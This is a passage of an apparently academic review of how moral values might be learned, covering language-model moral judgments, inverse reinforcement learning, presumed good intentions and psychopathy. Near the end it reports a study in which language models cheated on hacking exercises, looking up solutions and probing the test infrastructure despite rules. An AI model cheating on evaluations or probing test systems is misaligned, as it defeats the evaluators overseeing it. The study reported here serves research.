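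Sixteen matching answers is a demanding standard. A model with a one in ten chance of departing from its first answer at each new wording would meet it only about a fifth of the time. The models also chose their answers partly at random, so they might have contradicted themselves even if the wording had stayed the same. But the largest model changed its answer 16 percent of the time on average when the labels stayed the same and 25 percent when the labels changed too. People's intuitions also shift with the wording of a story, as Mikhail and colleagues noticed, but presumably not when a label merely changes from a number to a letter.

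The models were much more accurate when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, and their accuracy stayed high across the different wordings. So they had learned that killing people is bad, but had not learned a stable way to choose between one death and another.

### Moral judgment before fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so a chatbot's moral verdicts may come from fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) avoided this problem by studying four open models that had only been pretrained. They wanted to get moral verdicts from these models without showing them any human verdicts as examples.

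Their method starts with claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels a few true or false at random. It then adds and revises labels step by step, favouring changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from the others and penalising contradictions. The procedure uses no information about which claims people accept. If the final labels match human verdicts, the model must already have had some way to group acceptable acts together.

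The labels from all four models matched people's verdicts at least 81 percent of the time on 2,024 everyday judgments from a collection called Norm Bank. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had done little better than guessing when the researchers asked it directly for verdicts. Fine-tuning the models on their own labels worked about as well as fine-tuning them on human labels.

The results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short scenarios that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain helped to write and label. On commonsense cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67 to 96 percent. On the test of utilitarian thinking, in which the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences, accuracy rose only from 49 to 60 percent.

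So pretraining seems to supply much of what these benchmarks measure, and fine-tuning mostly makes it easier to elicit. However, both collections are public, and some of the ETHICS cases come from a Reddit forum where people vote on who was in the wrong. The models may have read some of the cases in pretraining, with the votes attached. Everyday cases also rarely depend on the means principle, so high scores on them don't show that pretraining teaches the principle.

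### Whether models have a moral faculty

On the moral grammar view, a dedicated faculty produces moral judgments. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for something comparable inside 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a few words, one version better than the other. Some pairs concerned morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

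The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier words. They gave a model one version of a phrase, replaced a single head's output with that head's output for the other version, and measured how much the verdict changed. In each model, they took the ten heads that an initial search had linked to moral verdicts and tested them on the new pairs.

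These heads were just as important for judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut. When the prompt contained the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the others, a ratio of 1.00. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

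Yet the models could tell morality from manners. After five examples, every model agreed with the human raters about which standard applied on 81 to 92 percent of prompts. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues also removed the information about which standard applied. This weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent in seven of them, and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

A learner can therefore use mostly the same components to judge thefts and rude remarks and still distinguish between them. This weakens one argument for a moral faculty in people, that even three-year-olds treat moral rules differently from conventions. People may still have such a faculty, since a brain may be organised quite differently from these networks. Part of what Liga and colleagues found may not concern norms, because the same heads also responded strongly when something good or bad merely happened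 to a person.

### As many words as a child hears

Testing the weak claim requires models that learn from much less text. The annual BabyLM competition limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. A child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so hearing 10 million takes about one and a half to five years. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023, *Mini Minds*) entered two small models, Bebeshka and Zlata, in the 10-million-word category, then tested both on ETHICS.

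| ETHICS task | Bebeshka, fine-tuned on labelled cases | Zlata, shown 15 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 65% | 51% |
| Duties and exemptions | 71% | 50% |
| Character traits | 74% | 72% |
| Which experience is more pleasant | 69% | 50% |
| Commonsense | not tested | 53% |

The fine-tuning undermines Bebeshka's scores as evidence against the weak claim. For each task, the researchers trained the model ten times over on a large set of cases labelled with the correct verdicts, then tested it on new cases of the same kind. No child gets moral lessons in that form. The scores show that a small network can learn these verdicts from plenty of labelled examples, but not that it learned anything about morality from the 10 million words it was first trained on. To find out, researchers would have to train an identical network only on the same labelled cases and compare the two.

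Zlata had a fairer test and scored close to chance on four of the five tasks. It did better on the fifth, matching people to character traits, such as connecting "caring" with someone who would never harm his friends. Proskurina and colleagues think this may be because the task resembles the one-word replies common in recorded conversation. Zlata's failures are also weak evidence for nativism, because a model this small may not have been able to infer the task from 15 examples, and adults wrote the cases in adult language.

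The training text also matched a child's exposure to language only in quantity. Recordings of talk involving children made up 5 percent of it, film and television subtitles 31 percent, and the regular and simplified editions of Wikipedia 25 percent. Text also leaves out everything a child sees. In a 2024 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vong and colleagues trained a network on video and sound from a camera that one child had worn over about a year and a half. The network learned to match words to new pictures about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. So a child's experience contains enough to teach a general learner what "ball" means, at least roughly. Learning which acts count as wrong may be much harder, because a camera can't record wrongness the way it records a ball.

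### Text that already contains the answers

The main objection to using large models as evidence is that their training text already contains adults' moral verdicts, including philosophers' discussions of the trolley cases, which usually state the means principle too. A model that gives the same verdicts as people on these cases may be repeating its training text. Its success would then show that the text was a rich source of evidence, but not that a child's experience is.

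This objection succeeds as a defence of the weak claim. It supports the strong claim much less, because a learner that learns a principle from a text that states it still didn't have it built in. But the model must have learned something it can apply to new cases, and new stories can test whether it has.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and members of the public to identify what mattered morally in a story, weigh it and reach a conclusion. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 published stories, no model did worse than the public on any of the five measures. GPT-4o did best at identifying what mattered, with an estimated 58 percent chance of beating the human answer.

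Kilov and colleagues then used 12 new stories that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 41 percent chance of beating the human answer. No model was significantly worse at drawing a conclusion from the facts it had picked out.

Memorisation may not explain the reversal. The second set of stories was new, but the relevant facts in it were also harder to find, and either change could have lowered the scores. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each story. And the models didn't do badly at every stage with the new stories, as they should have if they had only been repeating published answers.

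### An experiment on what a child could learn

To answer the objection properly, researchers need to control what a model reads. Linguists do this with ablation experiments, in which they remove the sentences that supposedly teach a rule from the training text and check whether the model learns the rule anyway. If it does, those sentences weren't necessary. A similar experiment on the means principle might go like this:

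1. Collect about 30 million words of the talk that young children hear, including the scoldings and excuses, with notes on what was happening at the time.
2. Make two copies. From one, remove everything that explains or illustrates the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. From the other, remove the same amount of unrelated talk.
3. Train several models from scratch on each copy, without any moral labels.
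4. Give the models new stories in a child's vocabulary, in many different wordings, that vary means and physical contact separately. Measure whether "that was naughty" or "that was all right" is the more probable next sentence.
5. Ask factual questions about the same stories, such as what made the trolley stop.

If the models trained on the first copy drew the distinction, the weak claim would be false for the means principle. If only the models trained on the second copy drew it, the removed passages would matter, and researchers would need to find out how often children hear anything like them. If neither group drew it but both answered the factual questions well, nativists would have their best evidence so far. If the models also failed the factual questions, the result would show only that they had not understood the stories.

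A third copy of the text, in which adults scold children for harm caused as a side effect and excuse harm used as a means, could test for hidden biases. Some linguists argue that language models can learn "impossible" languages that children can't learn naturally. Others have found that models learn at least some of these languages less readily than real ones. If a model learned the reversed morality as easily as the ordinary one, it would have no built-in preference for the means principle, and its success with the ordinary text would count fully against nativism.

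Filtering would be the hardest part, because researchers can't remove clues they haven't thought of. A child might infer the distinction from who apologises to whom, or from how long a parent stays angry. Researchers could at least publish what they removed, so that nativists could say before training whether any remaining passage reveals the distinction.

### Why matching verdicts is a weak measure

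Most of these tests measure whether a model's verdicts match people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with some standard answer.

Snoswell and colleagues object that many moral questions have no standard answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. Suppose three people consider Ned, who sends the trolley towards a heavy man whose body will slow it. Ann condemns Ned because she thinks he uses the man as a means and that using people as means is always wrong. Bob agrees that Ned uses the man as a means but thinks this is sometimes acceptable. Cara thinks it is always wrong but doesn't think Ned does it. Neither Bob nor Cara thinks Ned did anything wrong. Most of the three therefore believe that Ned uses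 the man as a means, that using people as means is always wrong, and that Ned did nothing wrong, though a different pair makes up each majority. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues also object that researchers usually give the model a short story containing little except the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a family quarrel may leave out the one fact that matters, but only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

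A model can also reach the same verdict as people through the wrong process. Kilov and colleagues give the analogy of a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Asking a model for its reasons would help only if those reasons had produced its verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked whether they had.

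Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable. These tests seem right for a system that gives moral advice. But requiring good justifications is too strict when testing what a learner can acquire, since most people in the experiment by Cushman and colleagues couldn't explain why they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Consistency is a better test, because a model that has learned the means principle should apply it to new stories however the researcher words them.

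## What must be assumed to infer values from behaviour

Language models learn about values mainly from what people write, and people often write one thing and do another. A machine could instead infer values from what people do, much as economists have long inferred what people want from what they buy, calling the results revealed preferences. But even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation is consistent with any account of her values, unless the machine also assumes something about how she chooses.

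### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use it both to imitate people and to find out what they want. Any reward function that produces good driving is enough for imitating an expert driver. But a machine meant to serve the driver needs to know her actual aims, because it may pursue them by means she never used.

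The inference depends on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people get from wants to choices. The crudest model has them always making the best choice. A more common one makes them noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often:

P(a) ∝ e^(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after choosing option a, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1 and she values an apple one unit more than a biscuit, she will take the apple 73 percent of the time. A machine given β can calculate the one-unit difference from the 73 percent.

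Even with the right behavioural model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The differences are often harmless, as adding ten units to the value of every snack would not change what anyone eats. Some researchers do not try to recover the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, aims only for one that would lead players to respond roughly as they would under the true one. That is enough to predict what a player will do, but not to know what would be good for her.

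### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that doesn't know how people choose. A person's planner is their term for whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R is her reward function and π is what she would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. The machine observes only π and has to infer both p and R.

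Suppose someone offers Ada an apple and a biscuit every day, and she always takes the apple. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ada wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| The apple (apple +1, biscuit 0) | She takes whatever gives the most reward | Keep buying apples |
| To avoid the apple (apple −1, biscuit 0) | She always errs and takes whatever gives the least | Take the apples away |
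| Nothing (apple 0, biscuit 0) | She takes the apple out of fixed habit | Nothing helps or harms her |

Each explanation predicts with certainty that Ada will take the apple, so by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same no matter how long the machine watches her.

The second explanation, that Ada is reliably wrong, seems absurd because we assume that people mostly get what they are after. We can't infer that assumption from her choices, even if we also watch her choose between other things, because a planner that always errs could err there too.

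The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the behaviour that the machine observed. Every such pair fits that behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has no more behaviour to learn about. In the problem of the ten situations, by contrast, a child could have learned the remaining verdicts one by one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

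Whatever the machine decides to do, there is some reward function that fits the observed behaviour and under which the machine loses at least half the reward it could possibly lose.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't single out the right pair of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both.

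Suppose a program models Ada sensibly, calculating what she will do from a taste for apples, some concern for her health and a tendency to underestimate how long things take. A slightly longer program can produce the same behaviour but model her as acting entirely from habit and wanting nothing. Another can model her as wanting to do exactly what she does, so that if she knocks over the milk while reaching for an apple, she wanted to spill it. A third can reverse her values and have her always seek the least reward, which takes little more than adding two minus signs.

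These empty or reversed explanations are therefore nearly as short as the shortest one, but even a small difference in length can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program, so an explanation ten bits longer than another is about 1,000 times less probable. No later observation can change that ratio, because the explanations all predict the same behaviour. If the sensible account of Ada were the shortest, a simplicity prior might still favour it strongly.

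Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person's values is not the shortest one that fits their behaviour. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict this effect without classifying it as a mistake or a taste, but a sensible account of the person has to classify it, along with hundreds of other quirks. Those classifications make the program longer without improving its predictions.

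This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that many such decisions don't follow from a few general rules. People's disagreements suggest that this is true. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational when they hear an argument for the other one. As for the reversed explanation, a difference of a few bits in length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates apples, especially since the choice of programming language can determine which explanation is shorter.

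Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Measuring the program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated doesn't solve it either, because an explanation could treat half of Ada's behaviour as habit and the other half as exactly what she wanted.

### What the person believes

Choices also depend on beliefs, which a machine can't observe directly. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a strong hand. It loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls the bet. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. Opposite motives can therefore lead her to the same choice if her beliefs also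 differ.

Examining how Alice decides could show what she wants. If she calculates from the cards, she is after the money, and if she studies Bob's manner, she is after Bob. But the observer has to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob. Byrnes faces the same problem with the unlabelled patterns in the cortex.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and attitude to delay all at once. If researchers already know the reward, they can recover the beliefs more easily. Its example is a server in a match, who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

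When a machine leaves out something that affects a person's choice, it can mistake that influence for part of the person's values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward may include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the machine doesn't account for a closed bridge, a driver who takes a detour around it would seem to prefer the longer route.

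### Learning people's mistakes from data

A designer could try to have the machine learn what kinds of mistakes people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this matters with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work. But a machine that attributed her behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

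Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues rely on assumptions to learn a planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person's choices are close to the best ones.

They tested these ideas on simulated people who moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation, some were overconfident or too cautious, and half also chose with some randomness. A neural network represented the planner. After the machine inferred the rewards, it acted on them, and the researchers measured what share of the maximum true reward it obtained.

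| What the machine assumed or learned | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational choices | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The machine that started from scratch learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. On new grids, it predicted a perfect chooser's moves 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the machine that started from a near-perfect planner. So developers can't check whether a system has learned someone's values by testing how well it predicts that person's behaviour.

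Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because a neural network only approximates planning. An exact calculation that assumed perfect choices obtained 98.1 percent of the reward when the person chose perfectly, about 11 points more than the learned planners in their main comparison, but only 8.7 percent when the person chose noisily. The assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks is also doubtful outside a grid world, since someone may be cautious with money and reckless on a bicycle.

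Mistakes can even help a machine infer a person's values, provided its model of the person accounts for them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), the rational choice is to move away from a hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so a rational person's choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks falling into the hole to reach the larger reward, so their choice shows where that reward is.

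### How much harm a wrong assumption does

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed for some errors.

One of these errors concerns the discount factor, which determines how much less a reward counts for each step a person has to wait. For someone with a factor of 0.90 a year, losing 90 units now and gaining 100 in a year cancel out. Suppose her reward function attaches an immediate loss of 90,000 and a gain of 100,000 a year later to moving to the coast. These also cancel, so neither affects what she does. At a factor of 0.91, however, the same pair is worth 0.91 × 100,000 − 90,000, or 1,000 units, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.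 An observer can't tell from her behaviour how large such hidden pairs are. A machine that has the factor even slightly wrong may therefore infer a reward function almost unrelated to hers.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the machine assumes a wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two functions are nearly unrelated. The same is true if it is wrong about what people's actions lead to. A wrong value of β doesn't cause this problem, because it changes only how strong a preference seems.

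These are worst cases, and few people's values contain enormous sums that happen to cancel. In simulations by other researchers, cited in Skalse and Abate's longer paper, wrong models could cause large errors, but better models reduced them. A designer could also exclude strange reward functions in advance, for example by assuming that only a few features of the world matter to people. That assumption would be another inductive bias, and it would have to avoid excluding the true values.

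### Asking people as well as watching them

People can also tell a machine what they want. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) suggest that a learner could treat a statement such as "Family comes first!" as a constraint that relatives must count for more than anyone else.

Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to what people say about their values, because talking is behaviour too. A planner that makes Ada take the apple she hates could also make her say that she loves it. With talk, though, a value learner can assume that people usually mean what they say, which is much simpler than a full theory of human error. That assumption isn't entirely safe, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook their own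 biases.

The ratings that developers use to fine-tune chatbots fall somewhere between talk and action. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater who doesn't always read carefully:

log-odds of choosing answer i = attention × (value of i − value of j) + default

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 73 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If attention is 1, the longer answer may be one unit better, with no default, or one unit worse, with a default of 2 in favour of length. Neither more ratings of the same kind nor a larger network can separate these explanations. A prior might make one of them more probable, but the ratings could never correct that prior if it were wrong.

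Developers can better separate raters' values from their habits by changing the conditions under which raters choose. If developers suspect that raters favour whichever answer comes first, they can swap the order. If they suspect that raters favour long answers, they can ask some of them to check each answer line by line. Each test requires somebody to have thought of the habit first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that human feedback can produce useful behaviour even though it only partly determines the reward.

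### How people presume good intentions

People often agree about each other's motives, although they face the same problem as a machine that learns values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. An experiment has identified one assumption that people seem to share.

In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) told adults that Hank threw the switch in a version of the switch case, but not what he was trying to do. Even so, 59 of 60 participants said he meant to save the five, not to kill the one. Mikhail's model relies on this presumption.

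Participants might have reached this answer by reasoning that if Hank had wanted people dead, he could have left the switch alone and let the train kill five. To test this, the researchers reversed the numbers for a second group, so that Hank saved one person by sending the train towards five. If people were judging by the number of deaths, they should have concluded that he meant to kill, but 54 of 57 said that he meant to save the one.

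In a story for 133 children aged three to six, a girl called Sally puts up a gate to block a squirrel. The gate saves five children's cookies but sends the squirrel to a sixth child's cookie. The researchers asked whether Sally made the sixth child sad on purpose. The table shows how many adults said that Hank meant the good effect, and how many children said that Sally did not cause the bad effect on purpose.

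| What the story said about the motive | Adults: five saved, one killed | Adults: one saved, five killed | Children: five cookies saved, one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 60 | 54 of 57 | 33 of 50 |
| The agent meant the good effect | 53 of 54 | 50 of 51 | 28 of 47 |
| The agent meant the bad effect | 18 of 55 | 10 of 57 | 5 of 36 |

In all three columns, people who heard nothing about the motive answered much like those who heard that it was good. In the reversed story, throwing the switch is equally strong evidence for either motive, so people's answers must come from what they already assume about motives. Levine and colleagues call this assumption a good intention prior.

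The adults had only two answers to choose from, so the experiment can't show how many would have said that Hank panicked or didn't care. The result for children is less clear, because even when the story stated that Sally wanted to save the five cookies, 40 percent of them said that she made the other child sad on purpose. Perhaps they take "on purpose" to mean something broader than "as her goal", as in the earlier side-effect stories.

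Presuming a good motive is also different from approving of the act. Only 30 percent of the adults who heard nothing about Hank's motive in the reversed story thought throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 72 percent in the original.

Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is innate or learned. They consider it a good candidate for being innate, but they also describe how infants might learn a similar one. When a woman pulls a cloth with a toy on it, twelve-month-olds assume the toy is her goal, but ten-month-olds do so only if they have already seen her reach for it. The older infants may have learned from many simpler cases that people usually want the toy and not the cloth, which would be an overhypothesis about goals. The children in the study mostly came from stable, nonviolent homes in New Jersey, and Levine and colleagues note that people who see more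 deliberate harm might presume less.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires people to assume something, but the assumption need not be about morality, so the result doesn't by itself favour nativism about morality. A child knows from her own experience what it is like to want an apple and reach for it. If she assumes that others are like her, she can interpret their reaching too. In Shah and colleagues' terms, she knows the rewards for some tasks because she did them herself. Her assumption that others are like her doesn't come from watching them, but it would help her understand a ball game as much as a quarrel. A machine has no such experience to start from, so its designer has to supply a substitute.

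A designer who copies the good intention prior must also decide how easily evidence can overturn it. Suppose a machine starts with a 95 percent probability (odds of 19 to 1) that a person means well, then sees two independent clues that are each ten times as likely if he means harm. It would then assign an 84 percent probability to his meaning harm. If it had started at 99.9 percent, the same clues would raise that probability to only 9 percent, and a patient swindler could exploit this.

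### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show how much a machine could learn about people's values once it has suitable assumptions. Their model concerns how people weigh their own welfare against that of others. In its basic form, a person's utility is:

U = (1 − g) × own welfare + g × Σ aⱼ × welfare of person j

Here g is how much she cares about others in general, and aⱼ is how much she cares about person j. The model builds aⱼ from weights on a few kinds of relationship instead of learning a separate number for every pair of people. If j is her cousin and belongs to her group, aⱼ includes the weights for relatives, for group members and for people in general.

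Suppose Ben can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 25, and his g is 0.5. If his brother has an a of 0.6, helping him is worth −5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 25, or +2.5. If a stranger has an a of 0.2, helping her is worth −2.5. With β at 1, Ben will help his brother 92 percent of the time and the stranger 8 percent of the time. A learner that knows g can infer from a few such choices that the brother's a is probably above 0.4 and the stranger's below it. It can then predict how Ben will treat a cousin it has never seen.

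The model is hierarchical, meaning that it infers a group's norm and each member's weights together. It assumes that members' weights cluster around the norm, so evidence about Ben also improves its initial estimate of his neighbours' weights.

| What the model assumes | What it learns |
|---|---|
| People are noisily rational | How much weight each person gives to each kind of relationship |
| It knows how each outcome affects everyone's welfare, on a single scale | The typical weights in each group |
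| Six things matter: oneself, relatives, one's group, everyone, people who return favours, and members of a wider cooperative circle | Who has a relationship of returning favours |
| It can see who is related and who belongs to which group | Who belongs to the cooperative circle |
| The weights on these relationships are never negative | |

The assumption that no weight is negative builds in something like a presumption of good intentions. A learner with this model can't conclude that Ben wants to hurt his brother and always helps him by mistake.

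Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on an invented society of 20 people in two groups. The learner received data on up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It soon inferred how people in its own group weighed each relationship, but remained uncertain about the other group. It identified the cooperative circle quickly but took longer to identify individual exchanges of favours, because they were rare.

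The model also describes how a learner forms its own values. The learner moves its weights towards those of the people it cares about. It also adjusts them when it becomes attached to someone its principles undervalue, much as in May's account of changing American attitudes. In one set of simulations, concern for people outside the group became dominant within three generations when a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a random person, but little changed when only 5 percent did.

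These results come from simulations in which people chose by the rule that the learner assumed. They show that the learner can recover weights when its behavioural model is correct, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that nobody can check whether the model is correct from behaviour alone. Some of the assumptions are false for real people.

The model does not include rules such as the means principle, though Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest adding them. Suppose a man diverts a trolley from five strangers towards one, but refuses to push one stranger off a footbridge to save five. If he is choosing by welfare alone, diverting the trolley suggests that he values one stranger less than five others, and refusing to push suggests that he values one more than five. The model would have to treat one of his choices as noise. To explain both choices, the machine would need the concept of using someone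 as a means, or at least of pushing him, before observing the man's behaviour.

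## Whether a system that judges well also acts well

A machine that knew exactly what Ada wants would still need a motive to give it to her. People sometimes lack such a motive too, and do things they consider wrong. Most of these lapses are brief and end in guilt, so it is hard to tell whether the person's knowledge or motivation failed. Psychopaths are more informative because they repeatedly do serious wrong and seem to feel little guilt.

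### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves weak empathy, little guilt and little attachment to other people. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, psychopaths show weaker bodily reactions to other people's distress and are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. But they seem to understand other minds normally on tests that don't involve emotion. If judging harm correctly requires feeling for victims, psychopaths should judge it badly.

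In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave dilemmas like the trolley cases to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers. The three groups' answers followed the same pattern, and all three thought it less permissible to sacrifice someone if the agent had to touch the victim. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The strong form of moral grammar predicts this result.

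However, the study compared only 14 people with 23, so it had about a three in ten chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized. The result makes it unlikely that psychopaths are blind to the moral features of these stories, but they could still have a milder impairment.

An earlier study had suggested the opposite. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders on a test, originally designed for children, that asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that young children say a teacher can permit talking in class but can't make it acceptable to pull someone's hair. Blair's psychopaths tended to say that both would be wrong even with permission. One explanation is that people who don't feel for victims can't see why hair-pulling differs from talking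 in class.

But this is a strange mistake for people with no moral understanding, because it makes them too strict. Offenders who hope for release have a good reason to condemn everything on the list. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive by telling 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asking which ones. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

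Sorting acts correctly may require only knowing what other people condemn. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes a study that separated this knowledge from a person's own standards. Some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. Both kinds of answer helped explain why people with more psychopathic traits respond differently to dilemmas, so their grasp of social standards may not be entirely normal.

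Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found a clearer split between judgment and choice. They asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone for the greater good and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students only reported what they would do, but such reports are closer to conduct than judgments of acceptability are.

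Other evidence is less consistent with this view. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* cites a pooled analysis in which young offenders showed less developed moral reasoning than other adolescents, especially if they were callous. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy were related to dilemma choices in contrasting ways, which may explain why studies that use a single psychopathy score disagree. Trolley stories may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles and don't isolate judgments about causing distress, where psychopaths' emotional deficit should matter most.

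On balance, psychopaths seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong, but that knowledge has unusually little effect on what they do. A person therefore needs something besides this knowledge to act well, but the missing element could be sympathy, fear of punishment or a more general respect for rules.

### A readiness to follow rules

Nichols thinks people have a general respect for rules, meaning a disposition to follow them, so someone who learns a rule also acquires some motivation to obey it. The motivation can be weak, and hunger or anger can outweigh it, but nobody has to add it separately for each rule.

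Several experiments by other researchers support the idea. In one, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed young children a made-up game called "daxing". When a puppet played it differently, three-year-olds protested, although the mistake hurt nobody. In another, by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, adults moved a figure across a screen past red traffic lights. The rule was to wait for green, but waiting cost them money and walking on had no penalty. Many waited anyway, and those who waited longer tended to give more to strangers in other games.

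A disposition like this applies to silly rules as much as to rules against harm, and it would support unjust rules too.

Language models trained to follow instructions already have something similar. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 percent. Some models also switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but each had only one run per exercise and prompt, so those increases could be chance.

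So a stated rule has a large effect on what models do, as Nichols would expect it to have on people, but some models still break the rule. Whether a model breaks it may depend on what its training rewarded.

### One rewarded behaviour, several motives

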